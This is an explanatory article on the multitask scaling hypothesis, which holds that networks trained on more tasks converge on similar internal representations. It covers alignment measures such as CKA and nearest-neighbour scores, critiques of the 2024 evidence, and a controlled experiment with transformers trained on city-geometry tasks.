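# The Multitask Scaling Hypothesis: Does Learning More Tasks Make Neural Networks Represent the World Alike?

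## The hypothesis and the argument behind it

The multitask scaling hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal descriptions of the same things. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights, which training sets by trial and correction on examples. The network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers, then uses that list to compute an output, such as a label or the next word. Nobody prescribes what the numbers stand for, so two networks with different designs or training data could in principle produce lists with nothing in common, yet researchers keep finding common structure in them.

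In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gathered existing evidence that different neural networks represent the world in similar ways, added their own, and offered three explanations, including the multitask scaling hypothesis. Fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for one, so networks that learn more tasks should have less room to differ. The conference version's title adds the label "Position", which marks papers that argue for a view, and only a few paragraphs of it argue for this explanation. Part of that argument follows from elementary set theory, but the rest could be wrong.

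### Measuring whether two networks agree

Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function $f$ that assigns to every input $x$ a vector $f(x)$, a list of $d$ numbers. Comparing two networks' vectors number by number is hopeless: the lists may differ in length, and the seventh number in one has no reason to correspond to the seventh in the other. So the comparison goes through the inputs. For each network one computes how similar every pair of inputs is,

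$$K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product (multiply matching entries, add up the results). This table of similarities is the representation's kernel. Representational alignment is the degree to which two kernels resemble each other; the term has nothing to do with aligning AI systems to human values.

The measure on which Huh and colleagues mostly rely looks only at close neighbours. Take $n$ inputs. For each input $x_i$, let $S_f(x_i)$ be the $k$ other inputs that lie nearest to it under representation $f$, and $S_g(x_i)$ the $k$ nearest under $g$. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap:

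$$m_{\mathrm{NN}}(f,g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_f(x_i)\cap S_g(x_i)|}{k}.$$

A score of 1 means every input has the same $k$ neighbours in both representations, regardless of order. Unrelated representations score about $k/(n-1)$ by chance, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand images.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all pairs of inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Write the two kernels as $n\times n$ matrices $K$ and $L$, and let $H=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$ be the matrix that subtracts averages. Then

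$$c(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{c(K,L)}{\sqrt{c(K,K)}\,\sqrt{c(L,L)}}.$$

The quantity $c$ (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC) is large when pairs that are unusually similar in one kernel are also unusually similar in the other, and the division brings the result between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by one constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single feature changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be sensitive to such stretching because networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree on which directions are large.

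Huh and colleagues first measured alignment with CKA and found only a very weak trend toward it. They then switched to a nearest-neighbour score, arguing that it may not matter exactly how dissimilar two very different things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That reason is defensible, but they chose the score after seeing the weak CKA result.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

The paper's wider claim is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, and on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For example, a photograph of a street and a sentence about it both come from the same street. If a network must model the source of its data to handle that data well, an image network and a text network should arrive at similar models. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose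 prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond to training data in the analogy.

To explain the convergence, Huh and colleagues take apart what training does. In outline, it looks for

$$f^*=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{dataset}}[\mathcal L(f,x)]+\mathcal R(f),$$

that is, among all the functions $\mathcal F$ that the network is able to compute, one with a small average error $\mathcal L$ on the training tasks and a small penalty $\mathcal R$ for complexity. Each ingredient has its own hypothesis. The multitask scaling hypothesis concerns the error term: fewer representations are competent for $N$ tasks than for some smaller number $M$, so more general models should have fewer possible solutions. The capacity hypothesis concerns $\mathcal F$. If one best representation exists, two small networks may both be unable to compute it and settle on different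 substitutes, while two large ones can both reach it. According to the simplicity bias hypothesis, which concerns $\mathcal R$, deep networks lean toward simple fits to the data, and bigger networks lean harder.

A larger network can compute more functions, including more that fit the same data, so extra capacity by itself enlarges the set of solutions that the multitask argument is supposed to shrink. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on simplicity bias to shrink the set again.

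### From more constraints to fewer solutions

Every training example and every task rules something out. Suppose a network sees pictures of coloured shapes and must report whether each one is red. Any representation will do from which the later layers can read off redness, including one that has lost every trace of shape. Now add the task of reporting whether the shape is round, and the representations without shape information drop out. Write $S(T)$ for the solution set of a collection of tasks $T$: all the representations with which a network can solve every task in $T$. Then for any further task $t$,

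$$S(T\cup\{t\})=S(T)\cap S(\{t\})\subseteq S(T).$$

When a network has to learn another task, its representation must work for that task as well as the earlier ones, so the set of suitable representations can't grow. Adding a labelled picture has the same effect. Huh and colleagues add that more data brings performance on the training set closer to performance on the world at large, so the remaining representations should capture how the data came about. They conclude that networks trained on internet-scale data must end up with representations from a relatively small set, and they expect those representations to be similar.

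Most large networks are trained on a single objective, but Huh and colleagues argue that the common objectives each contain many tasks. Contrastive learning trains a network to place related inputs, such as two views of one scene, close together and unrelated ones far apart, and the resulting distances can be used for many classification tasks. A masked autoencoder reconstructs randomly hidden parts of an image, and each random mask creates a new reconstruction problem. Next-word prediction perhaps covers the widest range of tasks, since completing a sentence can require knowing geography, doing arithmetic, or guessing what a character in a story believes.

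### The same idea in neuroscience

Huh and colleagues point out that the core of this argument is older than the Platonic hypothesis. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) asked why networks trained only to name the objects in photographs, with no neural data, also predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of primates. Their answer is the contravariance principle, which holds that harder goals have fewer solutions, so a network and a brain that both reach a harder goal are more likely to do so in similar ways. For example, a huge variety of networks could tell two simple geometric shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into a thousand categories.

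Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The principle is a tautology under that definition, as they acknowledge. They don't claim that any task has a unique solution, and they expect solutions to be alike in the features that matter for the function. Based on the principle, they advise experimenters to start with the hard, realistic task, since a stripped-down version may have many very different solutions.

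The example doesn't strictly fit the definition, though. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories may not be able to tell those two shapes apart, so by the definition neither task is harder than the other. The multitask version is looser still, because it compares $N$ tasks with any smaller number, while the set-theoretic step works only if the smaller collection is part of the larger one. For example, five trivial tasks may well allow more representations than one difficult task.

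There is also a disagreement about network size. Cao and Yamins suggest making networks just large enough for the job, because smaller networks are more constrained. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) describes the original principle as informal and replaces it with theorems, which need a similar condition. The paper measures a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units (a network's elementary components) whose nonlinear behaviour a layer must use to solve it. It then proves that if the last representations of two networks match up to a linear map, the match extends back through the earlier layers, down to single units, except for vanishingly rare settings of the weights. But both networks must be minimal, which roughly means free of redundant units, and the paper leaves it to future work to determine whether real networks are. It is not obvious that models built as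 large as companies can afford would meet this condition.

### Gaps in the counting

The inclusion $S(T\cup\{t\})\subseteq S(T)$ allows equality, so a new task may not shrink the solution set. For example, a network that can already report the temperature in Celsius is not constrained further by having to report it in Fahrenheit. Suppose that solving a task means getting the right answer from a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the representation's numbers plus a constant. Then adding any number of tasks whose answers are weighted sums of the old answers, plus a constant, leaves the solution set unchanged.

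The prediction that more tasks bring more alignment depends on how tasks are counted. Sorting photographs into a thousand categories is one task, or a thousand yes-or-no tasks, or over a million if each labelled photograph is a separate demand. Huh and colleagues treat this kind of classification as a single task when they contrast it with richer objectives, yet they treat next-word prediction, also one objective, as a diverse set of tasks. In their comparison of 78 vision models, a task is one dataset in a benchmark. The solution set depends only on what the demands jointly require, not on how they are counted. But unless the count is fixed in advance, almost any result could pass as confirmation of the prediction. For linear readouts, the sensible count is the number of answers that are independent of one another, not the number of datasets. Yamins and Nayebi's count of required units,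 which also differs from the number of datasets, serves a similar purpose for nonlinear layers.

Even if the set of solutions does shrink, those that remain may have very different representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived all the perfect solutions of a two-layer linear network, which computes $\hat y=W_2W_1x$ and whose representation is $W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the representation to $QW_1x$ but leaves every output unchanged. This gave them enough freedom to choose a solution in which the vectors for the training items form the shape of an elephant when plotted. They also altered a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits so that its representation of 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set.

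Richer outputs do not necessarily remove such freedom, even though next-word prediction requires a full set of probabilities where a classifier needs only a label. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes both. If two models assign identical probabilities to every output for every input, and the outputs are varied enough, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. This guarantee fails if the probabilities are only nearly identical, as usually measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two models can then come arbitrarily close to the best possible score and still have representations that no linear map relates. Nielsen and colleagues found substantial dissimilarity of this kind among real image classifiers with similarly good performance. Under a stricter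 measure, closeness does imply similarity, and wider networks came closer by that measure in their synthetic tests, which is some evidence for the capacity hypothesis.

The largest gap in the argument concerns networks that share no tasks. Suppose one network learns only colour tasks and another only shape tasks, on the same pictures. Each new task can narrow the options of the network that learns it, but the remaining options may still differ between the two networks. Nesting relates $S(A\cup B)$ to $S(A)$ and to $S(B)$, but it does not relate members of $S(A)$ to members of $S(B)$. Convergence here requires a further premise, that each collection of tasks is rich enough to determine the same underlying quantities. The Platonic picture of a common reality supplies that premise informally, and a theorem on spanning tasks makes it exact for one class of models. Park (2026) tests disjoint task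 sets experimentally in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*.

### A stretch that changes the neighbours

Three points are enough to show how two representations can be equally good for every linear readout and still disagree about similarity. Let a network represent three inputs as P = (0,0), Q = (1,0) and R = (0,2), and let a second network represent them in the same way except that its first coordinate is four times as large, which moves Q to (4,0). By ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest neighbours are:

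| Input | Nearest in the first network | Nearest in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q (distance 1) | R (distance 2) |
| Q | P (distance 1) | P (distance 4) |
| R | P (distance 2) | P (distance 2) |

Any linear readout of the first network gives the same answers on the second once its weight on the first coordinate is divided by four. The two representations therefore belong to the same solution sets for every collection of tasks that linear readouts can solve. Their mutual nearest-neighbour score at $k=1$ is nonetheless 2/3, because P's nearest neighbour is different in the second network, and their CKA is about 0.64. Adding more tasks of this kind can't remove the mismatch, because no such task rules out only one of the networks.

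This is a simple case of the invertible map $Q$ above. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the next layer's weights can undo any such map. Scaling all vectors to the same length before comparing them, as Huh and colleagues do for vision and language models, wouldn't remove the difference between the representations, because stretching one axis changes angles as well as lengths.

### Simplicity bias as the tie-breaker

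Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models can learn the same mapping on the training data and still develop distinct representations. A billion-weight model, for example, might detect dogs quite differently from a million-weight one. Their argument therefore relies on simplicity bias to narrow the set of solutions. Some of this bias comes from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, and some, they argue, comes from deep networks' natural tendency toward simple fits.

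Braun and colleagues prove that in linear networks a preference for simple solutions can make representations alike. The perfect solutions that minimise the sum of the squared numbers in the representation and the squared readout weights all share a single table of similarities. Random disturbance of the weights favours exactly these solutions, but neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs singles them out. Braun and colleagues therefore call the preference an inductive bias rather than a general principle. A slightly different preference, for the smallest weights overall, also fixes a single table, but generally a different one.

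The three points show how the selection works and where it stops. Suppose the network has to report eight times the original first coordinate and, with a separate readout, twice the second. Only Q has a nonzero first coordinate. If that coordinate stays at 1, it needs a readout weight of 8, and the penalty is $1+64=65$. If it is stretched to 4, it needs a weight of 2, and the penalty is $16+4=20$. The penalty is lowest, at $8+8=16$, when the coordinate is stretched to $\sqrt 8\approx 2.8$. The second coordinate is already at its best value, so P is nearest to R. If another network has to report three times the first coordinate instead of eight, with everything else unchanged, the best stretch is $\sqrt 3\approx 1.7$, and P is nearest to Q. The two networks have learned the same quantities in different units, and the preference for simplicity gives P a different nearest neighbour in each.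 Simplicity selects among networks with identical training demands, but whether it also does so when the demands are merely similar is an empirical question.

Huh and colleagues also limit the hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. A system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. For a narrow purpose, a shortcut can be more efficient than a faithful model of reality, and Huh and colleagues expect such shortcuts to matter more if scaling runs into limits on energy and computing power. They don't say how many tasks, or which ones, make a system general enough for the argument to apply.

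## Evidence from existing vision and language models

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from comparing networks that others built for other purposes, to check whether the more capable ones represent data more similarly. Huh and colleagues ran two such comparisons in 2024, one among vision models and one between vision and language models, and alignment rose with capability in both. Neither comparison varied the number of training tasks while holding everything else fixed, and critics have since disputed what the second one measured.

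### Seventy-eight vision models

For the first comparison, Huh and colleagues collected 78 networks of two designs, vision transformers and ResNets. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. A ResNet passes small filters over the picture, and the number in its name is how many layers it has.

| Number | Design | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Vision transformers, from "tiny" to "giant" | Classifying photographs, reconstructing hidden patches, matching views of one picture (DINO), or matching pictures to captions (CLIP) |
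| 1 | ResNet-50 | None (random weights) |
| 11 | ResNet-50 | Contrastive learning on two photograph collections and nine synthetic ones |
| 49 | ResNet-18 | Contrastive learning on two photograph collections and 47 other realistic or synthetic ones |

Huh and colleagues measured ability with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 classification tasks that covers ordinary photographs as well as specialised and artificially structured images. They kept the networks frozen and trained only a linear readout for each task, on at most 10,000 images. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78 models. They then sorted the models into five groups by ability and computed the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using ten neighbours among 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a scene collection outside VTAB. The groups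 that solved more tasks had higher average alignment.

Success on the tasks does not fully explain why the strong models are so alike, because two models could solve all 19 by linear readout and still have different neighbours for the same input.

It is less clear that the number of tasks made the models' representations alike. The 19 tasks measure what a model can do after training, and a network trained on a single objective may solve most of them. The comparison is therefore evidence about whether representations that work for many tasks resemble one another, and only indirectly about whether training on more tasks produces such representations. The number of tasks that two models solve also affects how many they have in common. Two models that each solve 17 of the 19 must share at least 15, while two that each solve five may share none. Strong models could be more alike because they solve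 the same tasks, regardless of how many they solve.

The mix of models in the sample is another concern. Huh and colleagues do not list which models fall into which group, but the split is probably lopsided. Sixty-one of the 78 models are ResNets, and most of those learned from synthetic or otherwise unusual images, so they probably fill the weak groups, with the large transformers at the top. If so, the strong models also share a design and training on natural photographs, and some pairs may differ only in size. The weak models learned from dozens of different image collections, which would make them differ from one another regardless of the number of tasks. Comparing only the 49 ResNet-18s would be more informative, since they share an architecture and an objective.

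### Objective, architecture and size

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tried to separate some of these causes. They computed CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then tested whether pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another. They mostly are, with an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets. The training objective affected this consistency most, while architecture and model size mattered much less. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, had the most consistent similarities across datasets, and supervised classifiers had the least consistent.

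Ciernik and colleagues suggest that similarities between self-supervised models may be consistent across datasets because self-supervised training covers extremely heterogeneous tasks. This consistency doesn't by itself support the multitask hypothesis, because two models can be consistently dissimilar. On individual datasets, the self-supervised models were less alike than the models trained on images with captions. The effects of training objective and data are also hard to separate in this sample, because only image-text models had the very largest training sets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled dataset, was a supervised classifier.

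Ciernik and colleagues' results on ImageNet-1k, the standard test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories, fit the hypothesis less well. Many pairs of models did well on it but had low CKA. On datasets confined to one domain, such as flowers, they found no such pairs, and models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. The contravariance principle of Cao and Yamins suggests the opposite, that models should differ less on the more varied problem. Ciernik and colleagues think varied photographs give models more context to use, and so more ways to succeed. The results don't refute the principle, because neither problem contains the other, but they do count against assuming that a more varied or realistic problem is more constrained.

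### Photographs and their captions

The better-known result comes from comparing networks that take different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision transformers and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. For each pair of models, they compared layers across the two models and kept the highest alignment score. Alignment with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted text.

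The highest alignment scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They suggest that it may be partly because a short caption omits most of what a picture contains. To test this, they had a language model summarise very detailed image descriptions at several lengths, and the longer versions aligned better with the pictures.

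This evidence for the multitask explanation is even weaker than the vision-only comparison. The language models all learned to predict text, but they differ in size, data and skill. Attributing the trend to more tasks requires assuming that a better text predictor has in effect learned more tasks. The results for CLIP models, which had learned to match pictures with captions, fit the hypothesis more closely. These models lost some of their alignment with language models after further training on ImageNet classification alone. But that training also removed the captions, so it changed more than the number of tasks.

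### What the neighbour score picks up

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the pool of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million, and the ten-neighbour score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. If a small pool contains only one other picture of a car, both models may pick it because nothing else is closer. In a large pool, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make. Scores for pairs of models within one modality remained far higher, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools. The image-text score also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the pool so that it always covered the nearest one per cent, the same share as ten out of 1,024. Vision and language models evidently agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

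Longer captions do not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures, but image-text agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. It reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that correlates all pairwise distances, and 83–92% on CKA, which mainly reflects a few broad directions of variation.

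They also tested whether alignment had kept rising with language-model strength, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 pairs. On tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, recent models scored well above the older ones but did not show the extra alignment that the old trend predicts. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. The levelling-off is the finding in this dispute that bears most directly on the multitask hypothesis, because the recent models can answer more kinds of question but are no more aligned with the vision model. However, the vision model stayed the same throughout, which may itself limit how far alignment can rise.

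A different problem concerns model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that bigger models can score higher by chance. When representations have many numbers relative to the sample, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated data. And when researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers, deeper models get more draws. The remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that any real correspondence disappears, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search over layers. If $q$ is the score that about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

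$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-q}{1-q},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.30 with $q=0.20$, for example, becomes 0.125. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's rank fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. For the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on who is near whom, and that the evidence for global convergence mostly came from model size. (A correlation of 0.86 is compatible with the very weak CKA trend that Huh and colleagues reported, because it measures how regular a rise is and says nothing about its size.)

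### Local or global, links or distances

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 dispute that conclusion. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the neighbour score differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring distances. So they built a global measure that also ignores distances. They drew each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also rose with model size after the correction. They then penalised shared links whose lengths disagreed. When a 10% mismatch reduced a link's weight by about 60%, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global one to 35%. With stricter settings, the rise with model size also flattened. On this account, models converge on which items belong together, both locally and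 globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

However, the tree may capture less global structure than it appears to. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise swapping that link in for a longer one would shorten the tree. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models share. The models share more of the other links than expected by chance, but no trend with model size has been established for them.

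Shi and colleagues also question the correction for model size. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer. When the score is the best match across all layers, its threshold follows the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer that matched best. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising CKA trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, though that family had only three sizes. When they fixed the layers in advance and kept the original data preparation, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they examined. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

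How the data are prepared affects the results. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before comparing representations. Without clipping, the trends at middle layers reversed in one language-model family, on both CKA and the neighbour score. A trend that depends on such a choice is weak evidence for any particular explanation of convergence.

### How far the criticism reaches

Much of this does not apply to the vision-only comparison. Both vision models receive the same image, so incomplete captions can't be the problem. The neighbour score's chance level does not depend on model width, so the first of Gröger and colleagues' two biases does not apply either. Their tests, like those of You and colleagues, pair language models with image or video models.

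The size of the comparison set also affects scores for pairs of vision models, but less than for vision-language pairs. When Shi and colleagues varied the set from 256 to 16,384 pictures, each doubling lowered the ten-neighbour score by about 14% for pairs of vision models and by about a third for vision-language pairs. For pairs of language models that differ only in their random starting point, the score hardly changes with set size. The 78-model comparison used a thousand photographs, so it also tests fairly coarse agreement. It is unknown whether the gap between its strong and weak groups would remain with a much larger set. Its more serious weakness is still the mixture of models, which none of the measurement papers addresses.

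Huh and colleagues had already conceded some of the cross-modal points. Their mathematical argument assumes that a picture and its caption carry the same information. They expected a ceiling on alignment where this assumption fails, but didn't know whether it would matter in practice. Koepke and colleagues measured it and say that it does. Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors and a former adviser to three of the hypothesis's four proposers, is quoted in the Quanta article *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* as saying, "I think they're wrong, but that's what science is about." Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the four proposers, for discussing their disagreements openly. His remarks in the same article concern priorities more than measurements. He holds that finding what models have in common explains more than cataloguing their differences.

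### Adding data, adding tasks

A few studies come closer to changing the constraints themselves. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it using only weighted sums, on between 256 and 65,536 examples. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any of these sizes agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within limits set beforehand. With weight decay, which favours small weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. More data helped only when weight decay narrowed the choice among equally good solutions, as Braun and colleagues' analysis of linear networks would suggest. In larger image networks trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to what Shi and colleagues had predicted.

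The closest evidence on task breadth in existing models comes from neuroscience. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and examined, among other things, whether language models trained on more tasks match brain activity better. They should if task breadth pushes models toward one representation and brains are near it too. Researchers usually measure the match by fitting a linear map from a model's internal activations to the recorded brain activity and checking how well it predicts new recordings.

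Much of the evidence concerns instruction tuning, which is further training on many kinds of task phrased as requests, such as summarising or answering questions. Aw and colleagues compared 25 models and found that instruction tuning improved their match to brain recordings by 6% on average. Lei and colleagues also found an improvement, but Gao and colleagues, who controlled for model size, found no significant benefit. Fine-tuning on summaries of stories helped, though it adds only one task, and fine-tuning on moral reasoning gave no consistent gain. López-Cardona and colleagues consider the evidence generally favourable to the idea that added tasks drive convergence. That seems generous, given the lack of a significant benefit when model size was controlled for. Two models can also match the brain better and still be quite different from each other, because a linear map can use whatever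 part of each model predicts the recordings and ignore the rest.

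## A controlled test with seven geometry tasks

Park trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch instead of comparing existing models. The transformers all had the same design and length of training, but differed in which geometry tasks they learned.

### Cities without coordinates

The experiment uses a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants. A city's coordinates are its longitude and latitude, each multiplied by ten. The model never receives these coordinates, only a randomly assigned label for each city. A training example is a line of text such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, which gives the distance between two cities in map units. The distance task has only a million rows of training data for almost 26 million ordered pairs of cities, so a model that memorised its rows would fail on most other pairs. To do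 well, it has to learn something equivalent to the cities' locations.

| Task | Cities in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 | Length of the straight line between them |
| Compass | 2 | One of eight directions |
| Angle | 3 | Degrees, from 0 to 180 |
| Triangle area | 3 | Area in square map units |
| Perimeter | Several | Length of the outline |
| Inside | 1, plus several others | Whether the first city lies within the area the others enclose |
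| Crossing | 4 | Whether the line joining the first two crosses the line joining the last two |

Each model has six layers and predicts text one character at a time. To get a city's representation, Park gives the model a task name and the city's label, then records the model's internal numbers at the label's last digit and at the punctuation mark after it. This gives 256 numbers per city. CKA, the score from 0 to 1 that compares similarities over all pairs of inputs, measures how similar two models' representations of the cities are.

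### One task, two tasks, three tasks

Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently from one another. Park plotted the representations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The cities formed threads in the distance model, a sheet in the angle model, separate clusters in the compass model, and a diffuse cloud in the inside model. CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48 in layer 5, and the distance models differed most from the rest. Even models trained on the same task from different random seeds (starting points) could differ considerably.

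With two tasks per model, every comparison between different task combinations scored above 0.84. Some of those combinations share a task, which would make agreement less surprising, so Park also averaged only the comparisons between models with no task in common. That average rose sharply from one task to two and levelled off near 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, while layer 3 continued to improve with a third task. For one seed, Park trained models on all 21 pairs of tasks and all 35 triples, which allowed 105 comparisons between non-overlapping pairs and 70 between non-overlapping triples. This comparison stops at three tasks per model because two non-overlapping sets of four would require eight tasks. Variation between seeds also fell, with two-task models trained on the same tasks from different seeds scoring at least 0.89.

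These results address the largest gap in the set-theoretic argument, which doesn't cover networks that share no tasks. They also avoid the size bias that Gröger and colleagues found in comparisons of existing models, because all the models here are the same size.

### What the second task changes

All the single-task models except the crossing model reached high accuracy, and a linear readout could recover the cities' coordinates from them almost perfectly, so poor performance does not explain the differences between them. Adding a second task mostly changes which workable solution training finds.

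The distances between the cities already fix the shape of the map, apart from rotating, shifting or flipping it, which CKA ignores, so the second task doesn't need to supply missing information about the cities. The models differ in how prominently they represent the map. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* (2026), a companion paper on the same experiments, reports that all the models contain a linear map of the world and that training on more tasks enlarges it until it dominates the principal components.

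A feature's size affects CKA but not a linear readout, as with the stretched axis in the earlier three-point example. Two models whose largest features form the same two-dimensional map will therefore score high on CKA even if their smaller features differ. Park measured agreement only with CKA, so it is unclear whether each city's nearest neighbours also became more similar across models. The CKA trend here is strong, whereas Huh and colleagues found a very weak one among existing models, whose inputs vary in far more than two ways.

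It is still unclear why a second task enlarges the map. The last few layers may be able to compute distances from a thread-like arrangement, but not areas as well. Adding the second task would then rule out that arrangement, even though the arrangement contains all the necessary information. This explanation fits the multitask hypothesis well, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

### Variety of data and ease of training

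Park concludes that task diversity, "not just data quantity or performance pressure", drives the alignment. Every model trains on 42 million rows in total, but each task comes with its own million distinct rows, so a single-task model sees each row 42 times, a two-task model 21 times and a three-task model 14 times. Models with more tasks therefore also see more distinct data. A single-task model trained on two or three million distinct rows would separate the effect of task diversity from that of data variety, but Park does not report one.

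A shortage of information is probably not the reason, since each city appears about 390 times on average in a million distance rows, far more than needed to determine its two coordinates. More varied data could still affect which solution training reaches. More examples did so for Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoders with weight decay, and Park also used weight decay.

Another possible explanation is that adding tasks makes training easier. This effect can be large, as the crossing task shows. A model trained on crossing alone stayed near chance and never represented the cities' coordinates, but models could learn crossing when they trained on it together with any other task. Park suggests that the model builds a map from the other task and can then use it for crossing.

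Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found a similar effect in models that must infer a rule from examples in their input. One of their tasks depends on the signs of two hidden entries in a list. Models trained on it alone had made no breakthrough after a million steps. With one companion task, the breakthrough came after 26,500 steps on average, and with five it came after 2,300, although each task then received a smaller share of the examples. One language-like task sped up learning on the others but didn't become easier itself. Kim and colleagues measured learning speed, not whether the resulting representations were alike.

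Park argues that optimisation difficulty can't explain the convergence, because the single-task models also reach high accuracy and their representations have stopped changing by the end of training. That rules out unfinished training, but easier optimisation may still lead to a different solution. This is plausible because Park found that the representations are largely fixed after about the first 15% of training, while accuracy continues to rise. The arrangement of the cities therefore depends heavily on what happens early, before the model satisfies all the task requirements that are supposed to limit the possible solutions.

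### Adding a hundred invented cities

Park also tested whether a model with a good shared map can add new places to it. Park started with a model trained on all seven tasks, whose principal components look like a world map, and placed 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic. Park then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, using 100,000 questions from one task that each involved at least one new city, plus some of the original data to prevent forgetting. If the model put the new cities on its existing map, it should be able to use them in the other six tasks.

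After fine-tuning on angles, the model improved substantially on every kind of Atlantis question, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use the new cities only for distances. Transfer between two tasks tended to be better if models trained separately on those tasks had similar representations, though the relationship was noisy. Distance is the only one of the seven tasks that Park calls divergent, meaning that models trained on it alone have low CKA with models trained on other tasks. The evidence about divergent tasks therefore comes from a single example.

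The distance task also did harm when combined with other tasks. Park fine-tuned models on all 21 pairs of tasks and expected each to match the better of its two single-task counterparts. The pairs that clearly did worse all included distance. To see where the models represented the new cities, Park fitted a linear readout of the coordinates on 4,000 original cities and applied it to Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning had included distance. Park's plain-language summary says the new cities ended up in "a disconnected corner".

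A model that learned Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location itself was not the problem. A model twice as wide, with about four times as many parameters, showed the same interference from the distance task, so a simple lack of capacity is an unlikely cause.

Convergence after pretraining applies to cities the model has already answered many kinds of question about. It doesn't determine how further training will handle a new city's label. Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the current error, and Park hypothesizes that training on distance questions pushes the representations of new cities into directions that the other tasks don't use. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational.

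The result also shows a limit of the set-theoretic argument, because an extra task can narrow the set of solutions and still make training less likely to find the shared one. Placing the new Atlantis cities on the shared map would let the model answer both distance and perimeter questions correctly, so fine-tuning on both tasks doesn't rule out that solution. Yet the model fine-tuned on this pair didn't place them there.

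### Related experiments

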